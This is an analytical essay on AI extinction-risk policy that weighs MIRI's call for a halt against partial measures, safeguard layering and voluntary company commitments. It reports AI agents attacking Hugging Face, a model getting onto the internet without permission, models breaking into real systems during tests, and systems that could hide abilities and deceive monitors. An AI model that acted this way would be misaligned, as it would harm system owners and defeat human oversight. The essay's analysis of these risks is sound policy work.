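Many people who accept that the danger is serious want governments to license AI development, or to combine the competing projects into one international project so that nobody has to race. Scher and colleagues reject both proposals because, they write, nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including regulators and any international standards body. An inspector can't check that a company has followed the right procedure if nobody knows what the procedure is. A joint project would remove the pressure to hurry, but its scientists would still start out not knowing how to align advanced AI.

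This is a good objection to a regulator who approves most applications. But a regulator who doesn't know how to make superintelligence safe can still refuse to license it until someone does. Licensing would then amount to a halt within that country. A joint project could also decide to go slowly, or not to build superintelligence at all. Both approaches depend on how strict the people in charge are, and MIRI is pessimistic about that. It expects the usual political process to reduce most bills to ineffective compromises.

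Another proposal is to let AI advance while preparing society's defences. Scher and colleagues call this a noble aim but think it would be insufficient, because some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defence is possible, it may come too late. People might eventually secure every power station and hospital against AI hackers, but AI systems would probably be able to carry out attacks before that work was finished. Scher and colleagues also expect superintelligence to bring new dangers, perhaps advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation.

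They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. If they are right, defence can't make superintelligence safe. It could still prevent some disasters involving weaker AI, including the engineered plague that the book uses to show how a takeover might begin.

Scher and colleagues also reject the option of pausing later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and the longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find. Both reasons support acting early, but they apply to partial measures as much as to a halt.

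### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025), a research agenda by members of MIRI's governance team, compares a halt with three other futures. It rates each one for four dangers: loss of control, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and lock-in, which means a lasting bad order such as a stable world dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and are not numerical.

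| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments build the means to stop AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and uses it to stop its rivals | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little government interference | High | High | Mid | Mid |
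| Threat of Sabotage | Rival countries slow each other down by threatening to wreck dangerous projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher call every path except the halt "reckless and dangerous". The US National Project could in theory end the race, since a government with an aligned superintelligence could stop everyone else from building one. But it would have to stay ahead, avoid a war, keep control while AI systems improved themselves, and not turn into a dictatorship. Under Light-Touch, which is close to how things stood when they wrote, they expect companies to keep racing and foreign governments to steal the best models.

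A threat of sabotage works only if governments can see what their rivals are doing and act in time. AI projects would need enough security to keep terrorists out, but not so much that rival states couldn't monitor them. Barnett and Scher doubt that this arrangement would stay stable, and they think it carries a high risk of war. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower than under Light-Touch or a national project. By their own judgement, slowing AI down without a full halt can reduce the danger that worries them most, though it may increase others.

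The table compares whole futures, so it can't show what an individual law or safety technique would achieve. Light-Touch with strict security and mandatory testing would presumably be safer than Light-Touch without them. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that reality will probably mix the scenarios, and list research that could make a national project "marginally safer".

Their main request is also less than a halt. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop AI development if they later decide to. MIRI asked for the same thing in 2024. Governments could build one without everyone agreeing about extinction, and Barnett and Scher suggest it could have several levels, perhaps beginning with one that works only inside the US.

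They even see a use for a temporary halt in one country. If American companies were far enough ahead, the US could stop first and use its lead to negotiate. They think this would allow more time and send "a clear and costly signal" that the US took the risk seriously, which might make an international agreement more likely. So a measure that only postpones the danger can be worthwhile if people use the time well.

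### How much risk is acceptable?

Arguments for a halt often conflate the claim that partial measures barely lower the risk with the claim that the remaining risk is too high to accept. In 2024, MIRI said that nothing less than a shutdown will work, which is a claim about how effective other measures are. Scher and colleagues address how much risk people should tolerate when they write that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.

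To claim that partial measures barely work, a person must be very confident in the premises about alignment, final failure and a single builder. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is then only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and if any of them is false, more care or more time might prevent the catastrophe. The premises are probably correlated to some extent, which would raise that figure, but dismissing partial measures altogether would still require high confidence in all three.

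The argument from acceptable risk doesn't depend on catastrophe being nearly certain. Scher and colleagues point out that society takes strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of human extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people. Their main example is the nuclear industry. A danger one hundred times less likely and one million times less deadly would be a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing about 8,000 people, and most people would want strict rules for a reactor with those odds. Scher and colleagues don't cite a regulator's limit for their comparison, but the gap is so wide that the exact limit hardly matters.

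They also cite people who put the danger at around 10% or more. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. These figures are guesses, since nobody can measure the risk. Someone could accept them and still think that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too pessimistic.

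Partial measures still have value. If new laws cut the risk from 20% to 10%, they would halve the chance that everyone dies, even though the remaining risk would be unacceptable by the drafters' standard. That standard is a reason to keep going after the laws pass. It doesn't help much with a choice between bad options, which is how Kokotajlo sees the choice of Plan A.

The nuclear comparison doesn't lead directly to a halt either. Governments usually license reactors, inspect them and accept a small remaining risk. The equivalent for AI would be to let a company build superintelligence once it had shown that the risk was tiny. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt because they think nobody could show this today. That is still a premise about alignment, but it is weaker than the claim that alignment is bound to fail, and therefore much easier to defend.

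### Does partial adoption make matters worse?

Partial measures could be worse than doing nothing if restraint by some developers increased the danger. In a post defending the draft treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that when only some countries adopt a halt, the most cautious slow down while the reckless race ahead. Researchers might move to countries without restrictions, and companies there could undercut those that pay for safety. A government that thought it could build superintelligence first might rush to do so, and others might abandon the agreement and join the race if they weren't sure they could stop it.

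For restraint to backfire by handing the lead to someone reckless, four things would have to be true:

- The reckless developers are close enough to get ahead before the slowdown ends.
- They can keep advancing without chips, researchers or ideas from the developers who slow down.
- The slowdown doesn't persuade or force them to slow down too.
- They are so much more dangerous that the harm from their finishing first outweighs what the careful developers gain by taking longer.

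An example with invented numbers illustrates the last condition. Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one has a 40% chance. If the reckless developer has a 10% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 22%. The careful developer then slows down and uses the time to halve its own risk to 10%. This raises the overall risk only if the reckless developer's chance of finishing first goes from 10% to more than 40%. If the careful developer's risk stayed at 20% despite the extra time, any increase in the reckless developer's chance of finishing first would raise the overall risk.

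The example also shows a conflict between Yudkowsky's view that differences between companies don't matter and the argument that restraint is dangerous because it lets careless people win. If careful and reckless developers both had a 99% chance of killing everyone, it would make almost no difference which of them won. Slowing the careful one would then do little harm and might buy some time, though partial adoption might still increase the danger of war, as the team also warns. Amodei can consistently use the argument against a pause, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully people build AI.

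The governance team writes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", provided that the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and remote access to data centres. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. A coalition that included China, the US and their close allies could therefore deny outsiders new chips while the ones they had wore out. The team admits that better algorithms might eventually cancel this advantage, but thinks that would take a country with few chips many years.

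The temptation to stay outside an agreement would also be a problem for a full halt. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, that this temptation makes AI harder to control by agreement than nuclear weapons were. A coalition could at least use its control over the chip supply to make staying outside less attractive. A single company that slows down has no such leverage over its rivals, so whether its restraint backfires depends much more on how far behind they are.

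## How much is a partial reduction in risk worth?

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI is "enormously important", but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disappointed him. In a short online review, he objected that a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracts from technical and political measures that people could adopt now. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote a long reply, and MacAskill answered him in the comments. They disagreed largely about how much a measure must achieve to be worth having.

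### MacAskill and Bensinger

MacAskill imagines people aligning or controlling an AI slightly weaker than themselves, then using its help to align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Bensinger took this to mean that MacAskill wanted to race ahead and trust that progress would be gradual, companies would be careful and AI assistants would be useful. He thought nobody could be much more than 90% confident that all of this would hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. People wouldn't put their families on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing if they could stop it from taking off.

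Bensinger also denied that slower progress would help much by itself. He compared it to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold, and to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks tests of weak systems can't reliably show what a stronger one will do, just as someone watching a general whose army grows by one soldier a day won't know how he will behave once the army is big enough for a coup.

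MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misread him. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 1–10%, and thinks anyone whose estimate is between about 1% and 40% should favour an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, which means adopting many measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow down the period when AI systems improve AI. He supports government monitoring of computing power. But he isn't sure that slowing AI down today would help, and leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now is good, partly because society would recognise the problem sooner.

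Bensinger had written that MIRI considers present alignment work relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, since people might have AI assistance and extra time. He saw no case for thinking that only a global moratorium would change the odds. One commenter asked in return why anyone should be confident that such work will be sufficient, and doubted that MacAskill's easy wins would bring the risk below 50%, let alone to a comfortable 0.1%.

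A measure can fall short of this standard, or of Scher and colleagues' 10% limit, and still be worth adopting. One that cut the risk from 80% to 55% would more than double the chance of survival, from 20% to 45%.

Another commenter asked how small measures could add up to a delay of several decades, and why those measures didn't include proposing a plan that would work. MacAskill worries that the big proposal drives people away from the small ones. He had recently tried to persuade someone who could have doubled the world's philanthropic spending on AI safety, but failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and considered that a dumb idea. He also fears that people will conclude a ban is impossible and give up.

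Bensinger doubts that campaigning for regulation gets in the way of other safety work, and warns that calling a proposal unrealistic can make it unrealistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, each camp thinks its own message is also better publicity. The incrementalists want to stay on good terms with governments and industry, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-group-tested language. Losing one donor matters, but it is weak evidence of how the message affected everyone else who heard it.

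In a later conversation with another researcher, Bensinger accepted that he had probably misjudged MacAskill. He now thought they mostly agreed that the companies were irresponsible, that governments should monitor computing power, and that the world might want a slowdown or halt at some point. He wrote that agreement on such points matters far more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or something worse. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, another review, is also mixed. It recommends the book to the public as the best available explanation of the basic danger, but rejects its thesis and calls its recommendations poor.

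### Can people change the odds?

Amodei thinks the odds of disaster depend on how people build and govern AI, and he complains that others treat building it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but believes the right choices can make it very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

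Few of his opponents think the odds are fixed. MIRI also believes that human choices will decide the outcome, which is why it wants governments to choose a halt. The two sides disagree about how much people can change the odds without a halt.

The dice do capture one part of the problem, because alignment may be easy or extremely hard, and no law or company policy can change which. A careless company might succeed if alignment is easy enough, and even the most careful one will fail if it is hard enough, so care makes the biggest difference somewhere in between.

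### Yudkowsky's log-odds

Yudkowsky suggested a way to measure the value of a partial reduction in risk in his 2022 "death with dignity" announcement. He wrote that people should try to increase humanity's dignity, which he defined as the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

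If the chance of survival is *p*, doubling the odds raises it to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). How much this helps depends on the starting point:

| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of survival after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

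Each row adds exactly one bit, but the chance of survival rises most, by about 17 percentage points, when it starts at 41%. People who agree on how a law would change the odds could therefore still disagree greatly about how many lives it would save.

Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival gains almost as much from doubling the odds as someone who gives it a 90% chance. A pessimist therefore has grounds to dismiss a partial measure that doubles the odds only if they believe survival is close to impossible. Yudkowsky did believe this in 2022, when he joked about projects that double humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%".

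Small improvements can also add up. If sixteen measures each raised the odds of survival by a fifth, and none weakened the others, together they would raise the chance of survival from 5% to about 49%.

By this measure, Yudkowsky gives credit for work that he expects to fail. In one of his examples, research lets a company's staff warn their managers that an AI may be planning to deceive them, though he expects the managers to carry on. In another, the more careful companies decide to hold back, and Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world about a year later. He also wrote that if his gloomy view proved wrong in some helpful way, people's ability to benefit would depend on how much they had already done. This is a good argument for partial measures, though he told readers not to get their hopes up.

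He wanted a goal that people could make progress towards even when the chance of survival barely moved. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish finds the framing demotivating and doubts it would help him improve the odds. His title comes from card games, where losing players play to their outs by planning around the few cards that could still save them.

Log-odds can also be misleading when people choose between gambles. One reader compared a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better, because it gives a 0.55% chance on average. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.3%, so anyone who maximised average log-odds would choose the worse option. Someone explained in reply that log-odds are a guide for the short term, when survival is unlikely and people can expect more opportunities to improve it.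 In the long run, the aim is still the highest chance of survival, so policies should be compared in percentage points.

### When nobody knows how hard alignment is

Suppose alignment is either hard or moderately difficult, with equal probability. In the hard world, the risk of catastrophe is 95%, and a package of partial measures cuts it to 93%. In the moderate world, the package cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. Averaged over both worlds, the risk falls from 62.5% to 54%, a cut of 8.5 percentage points, of which 7.5 come from the moderate world.

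The package keeps some of its value even for people who are much more pessimistic. Someone 90% sure of living in the hard world should expect it to cut the risk by 3.3 percentage points, and someone 99% sure should expect about 2.1. With eight billion people alive, a 2.1-point reduction is equivalent to saving about 170 million lives on average.

These numbers are invented, but people on both sides admit to doubts of this kind. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI can do all AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one year, but he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration. Bensinger cites Paul Christiano, who probably did more than any other researcher to popularise the idea of gradual progress, but who in 2018 put the chance of a sudden jump at 30%.

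Yudkowsky has warned against similar reasoning, in which people notice that their plan can succeed only in an easy world and so decide to act as if they live in one. He thinks people who do this once keep doing it, assuming away one unpleasant fact after another until they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. The calculation above avoids this mistake because it gives the hard world its full weight. But he would doubt the estimate for the moderate world, since he thinks plans in this field nearly always work less well than expected. If the package removed 5 points of risk there instead of 15, the expected cut would fall from 8.5 points to 3.5.

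The same example helps to explain why pessimists put so much effort into campaigning for a halt. Suppose a halt would reduce the risk to 10% in either world:

- **Someone certain of the hard world** expects a halt to remove 85 points of risk and the package to remove 2. A campaign that made a halt just 2.4 points more likely would be worth as much as the whole package.
- **Someone certain of the moderate world** expects a halt to remove 20 points and the package 15. The campaign would have to make a halt 75 points more likely to be worth as much.
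- **Someone who thinks the two worlds equally likely** would need the campaign to make a halt about 16 points more likely.

Sixteen points is a lot to expect from a campaign. For comparison, Kokotajlo's group gives its own less restrictive plan only a 5–20% chance of happening. People can support both a halt and partial measures, and have to choose only when the two compete for the same money, staff or political attention, or when one makes the other less likely.

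### Do imperfect layers add up?

Most defenders of partial measures want several at once. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* covers four kinds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. It uses the word "playbook" because "plan" suggests that every step is necessary for success, whereas any of these measures could improve the odds on its own.

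Suppose three safeguards stand between a dangerous AI and a catastrophe, and each fails 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so three mediocre safeguards would make a good defence.

But safeguards often fail for the same reason. If there is a 20% chance of something that defeats all three at once, the chance of total failure rises from 2.7% to about 22% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027). The extra layers still help, since a single safeguard would fail 44% of the time in the same conditions. But a fourth layer would lower the chance of total failure only to 20.6%, and no number of layers could bring it below 20%. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower the chance of total failure to about 12% with just three safeguards.

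A sufficiently capable AI could be a common cause of this kind. Bensinger expects more powerful systems to get better at anticipating safety measures, hiding their abilities during tests and manipulating their developers. A single system might pass its tests, deceive the people monitoring it and find a way around its restrictions. Company managers could be another common cause. Bensinger says AI companies roll back their commitments at the earliest inconvenience. A company afraid of losing a race might weaken several safeguards at once.

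Layers of safeguards are more likely to fail separately if different people control them. An outside inspector can keep working when a company's managers lose their nerve, and a hospital with secure computers has some protection whichever company built the AI that attacks it. Separate control helps with human failures but does less against an AI that can outwit everyone involved, so layers are a better answer to the systems of the next few years than to superintelligence. If a superintelligence could defeat any set of safeguards, as MIRI expects, the chance that a single cause would defeat every layer would be close to 100%, and three layers would be little better than one.

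The calculation also assumes that each layer does some good. The playbook acknowledges that its support for careful AI projects is highly controversial and that many of its readers think such projects do more harm than good.

### Plans that survive a wrong assumption

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans that depend on everything going right. Its example is Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it considers the best from any frontier company. It lists eight conditions that the plan needs and says there are many more. If the eight were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance of all eight being true would be only 43%.

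The essay instead recommends taking several actions that each depend on a different condition. Suppose there are three actions, each of which would prevent a catastrophe if its condition held, and each condition has a 50% chance of holding. The chance that at least one action works is 87.5%, compared with 12.5% for a plan that needs all three conditions to hold. Google's plan has a little of this variety, because it aims both to train models that don't pursue misaligned goals and to limit the damage if that training fails.

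But multiplying probabilities like this can mislead. Bensinger mentions the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes a claim look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and multiplying. The conditions for a plan often hold or fail together. If Google's researchers were right about one hard question, they would probably be right about related ones too, and the plan's chances would be better than 43%.

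Breadth doesn't necessarily favour partial measures over a halt. According to the essay, the broadest published plan is Barnett and Scher's report, which recommends a halt, and a halt depends on the fewest conditions of the four futures the report compares. But one of those conditions is that rival governments agree, and the essay concedes in a footnote that the number of conditions matters less than the probability that they all hold. If a halt depended only on political agreement, and agreement had a 20% chance, the halt would still be less likely to succeed than a plan with eight independent conditions that each had a 90% chance.

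### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes what people could do with different amounts of political will. He also includes a Plan E, for a world where hardly anyone makes an effort. His Plan A differs from the one in *AI 2040*, though both rely on international cooperation and a long slowdown.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
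|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | Take about 10 years, invest heavily in safety and let AI advance slowly under control |
| B | The US government | Secure a lead of 1–3 years and use it for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend its lead of 2–9 months on misalignment, then quickly hand the work over to AI systems, perhaps in a makeshift way |
| D | A small team inside a company | Use a limited share of the company's computing power to get safety research out of its AI systems and prepare for a handover that might be safe |
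| E | Hardly anyone | Try to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A. The odds of avoiding a takeover are therefore 1:3 under Plan E and about 13:1 under Plan A, which is roughly forty times better, or a little over five of Yudkowsky's bits. If Greenblatt is even approximately right, there is a large difference in risk between doing almost nothing and doing as much as governments can.

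These percentages are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. They also describe whole situations, so the 68-point gap between Plans A and E can't all be due to ten years of extra time. People worried enough to adopt Plan A would probably be more careful in other ways.

Although Plan A has the lowest risk, Greenblatt thinks people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He considers how likely each situation is as well as how dangerous it would be. A modest improvement to a plan that people will probably use can save more lives than a large improvement to one they probably won't.

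Comparing plans like this can make a terrible risk look acceptable. One safety researcher gave a talk about a plan he thought would leave a 10–20% chance of AI takeover. He later wrote that the plan was "objectively unacceptable", and that he had lost sight of this partly because his estimate of the risk used to be much higher. Greenblatt's 7% is far better than 75%, but it is still about one chance in fourteen.

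### Resilience instead of prohibition

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this way of comparing policies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but there is no record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. Forecasters rely on personal judgement instead, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

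This is a good reason not to treat an expected cut of 8.5 points as a finding. But readers can still use invented numbers to see which beliefs a conclusion depends on. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable has also made a judgement about the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers could improve their estimate without danger, whereas if Yudkowsky is right about final failures, researchers might not learn whether the AI risk is real until the disaster happens.

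Their main reason for doubting the danger is that organisations don't trust a new system with important decisions until it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can catch it by examining the inside of a system and by using other AIs. But agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Gradual adoption offers little protection against a system that can do serious harm before anyone adopts it.

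They want governments to aim for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. They call it brittle because a leaked model or a cheaper training method could defeat it. This safety policy would also create a common cause of failure by leaving many people dependent on a few models, so that a single flaw could affect all of them at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

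In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent obstacle for AI, and say rivals can match the most capable models within months. MIRI's governance team would answer that advanced chips are such an obstacle, since so few factories can make them. Both could be right, because a shortage of chips makes it hard to train the largest models but does much less to stop someone from using a model whose weights are already public.

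Kapoor and Narayanan would use the available time to strengthen society's defences. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, governments could track access to dangerous materials, and security experts could use AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

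People can support these measures without sharing their proponents' optimism. *AI is not normal technology* calls the proponents' view that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because it would be dangerous to slow defensive technology while adversaries improve their weapons. But resilience, like other defences, can't be the whole response to superintelligence.

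Some measures reduce one danger but make another worse, so an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach can't include every measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think transparency, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would help whatever happens with AI. But they also favour competition and openly published models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because nobody can take back a model's weights once a company has published them.

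## What have voluntary commitments achieved?

Bensinger complains that AI companies roll back their commitments at the earliest inconvenience. People can check this, because the companies have made public promises about safety since 2023. Four questions help to judge a promise. Is it specific enough to tell whether the company broke it? Does keeping it require the company to give up anything? Can an outsider check whether the company kept it? Did the company keep it when a rival threatened to get ahead? A company can behave well even if its promise fails all four tests, but then outsiders have little reason to credit the promise.

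### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. Among other things, they promised to let people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

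Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's own published documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

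The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% elsewhere, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for catching insiders who might steal weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

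A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Other scores are probably too generous. The companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no such products and got the points anyway. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which they would want to do in any case for advertising.

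The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. So the scores are useful for judging disclosure but are only weak evidence about risk.

Many of the promises were too vague to break. For example, the companies would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", without saying what that involved. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released. The White House set up no system for checking what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, and that companies publish a progress report, perhaps after six months.

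### Seoul and the company safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a stronger promise. Each agreed to publish a safety framework saying which severe risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below the company's own threshold.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had described the basic design of such policies in September 2023. By February 2025 its list of published frameworks included those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These companies kept their promise to publish, which was specific and easy to check. Keeping the promise to stop would demand more of a company than publishing a document, and each company had set its own threshold for stopping.

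In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. With such a lead, it would still delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost that lead.

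Anthropic's pledge to pause is the clearest case of a commitment that did not hold under competition. The company removed the pledge for situations where rivals are close behind, which is when such a pledge matters most, because a company is then most tempted to carry on. Anthropic has a serious argument for the change, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one win. But the same argument applied when Anthropic made the pledge. The change shows that a company can rewrite its own rules before they constrain it.

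The new policy did give outsiders more to examine, because it requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks from its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report on AI systems automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of catastrophe, and expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. Publishing such arguments is better than keeping them private because outsiders can find their faults, but correcting an argument doesn't make the model safer.

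The policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would soon publish its own view of where it stood. The threshold offers limited protection because Anthropic itself judges whether it has been crossed.

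### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did more to restrain themselves in 2026 than in any earlier year. Most of this restraint came in the second half of the year, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

| Measure | When | Trigger | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Preparations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September |
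| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | From late September, with no fixed end | A model got onto the internet without permission | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Sale of earlier models |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | Product releases, including two new models on 9 November |
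| Anthropic makes new models wait before they help to build others | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier, announced on 30 November | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Safety research with the new model, and all research with older ones |

OpenAI acted each time because something had gone wrong. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pause, which covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and ended in time for the company to release its next flagship model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the September delay came after an internal model escaped past security safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the delay to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards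 in place, a condition that only OpenAI judges.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised safety concerns. A halted rollout is easier to verify than a pause in training, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but OpenAI's training is hidden from almost everyone outside the company. Giving up a finished product is also expensive, especially while a rival keeps releasing new ones.

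Shelving the model kept customers from giving tasks to a system that might exceed its instructions. This reduced risk, though nobody has measured by how much. It doesn't prevent accidents before release. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the model that got onto the internet in September was internal. METR had warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. The training pauses matter more for this danger, but outsiders can't check them.

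Anthropic also paused some of its testing. In July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into real computer systems during security evaluations. KTVU reports that staff found these cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026), the company explained on 31 August how it was resuming the work and announced new controls. Like OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's was a response to failures that had already happened.

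### Anthropic's six-week delay

The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident had forced it. It applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the length "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He promised to extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

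Tech Trenches, a blog by a software engineer, made the most detailed case for doubting this. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date in November or will see the training begin. The company also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic listed on the stock market.

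One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining new models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. This is plausible because The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models at the company, with training runs that finished in July, August–September and September–October.

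There are several reasons to believe that Anthropic's pause was real. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed. Another commenter argued that Anthropic would lose a lot of trust by inventing a pause and gain very little, and someone else expected that an employee would expose the lie.

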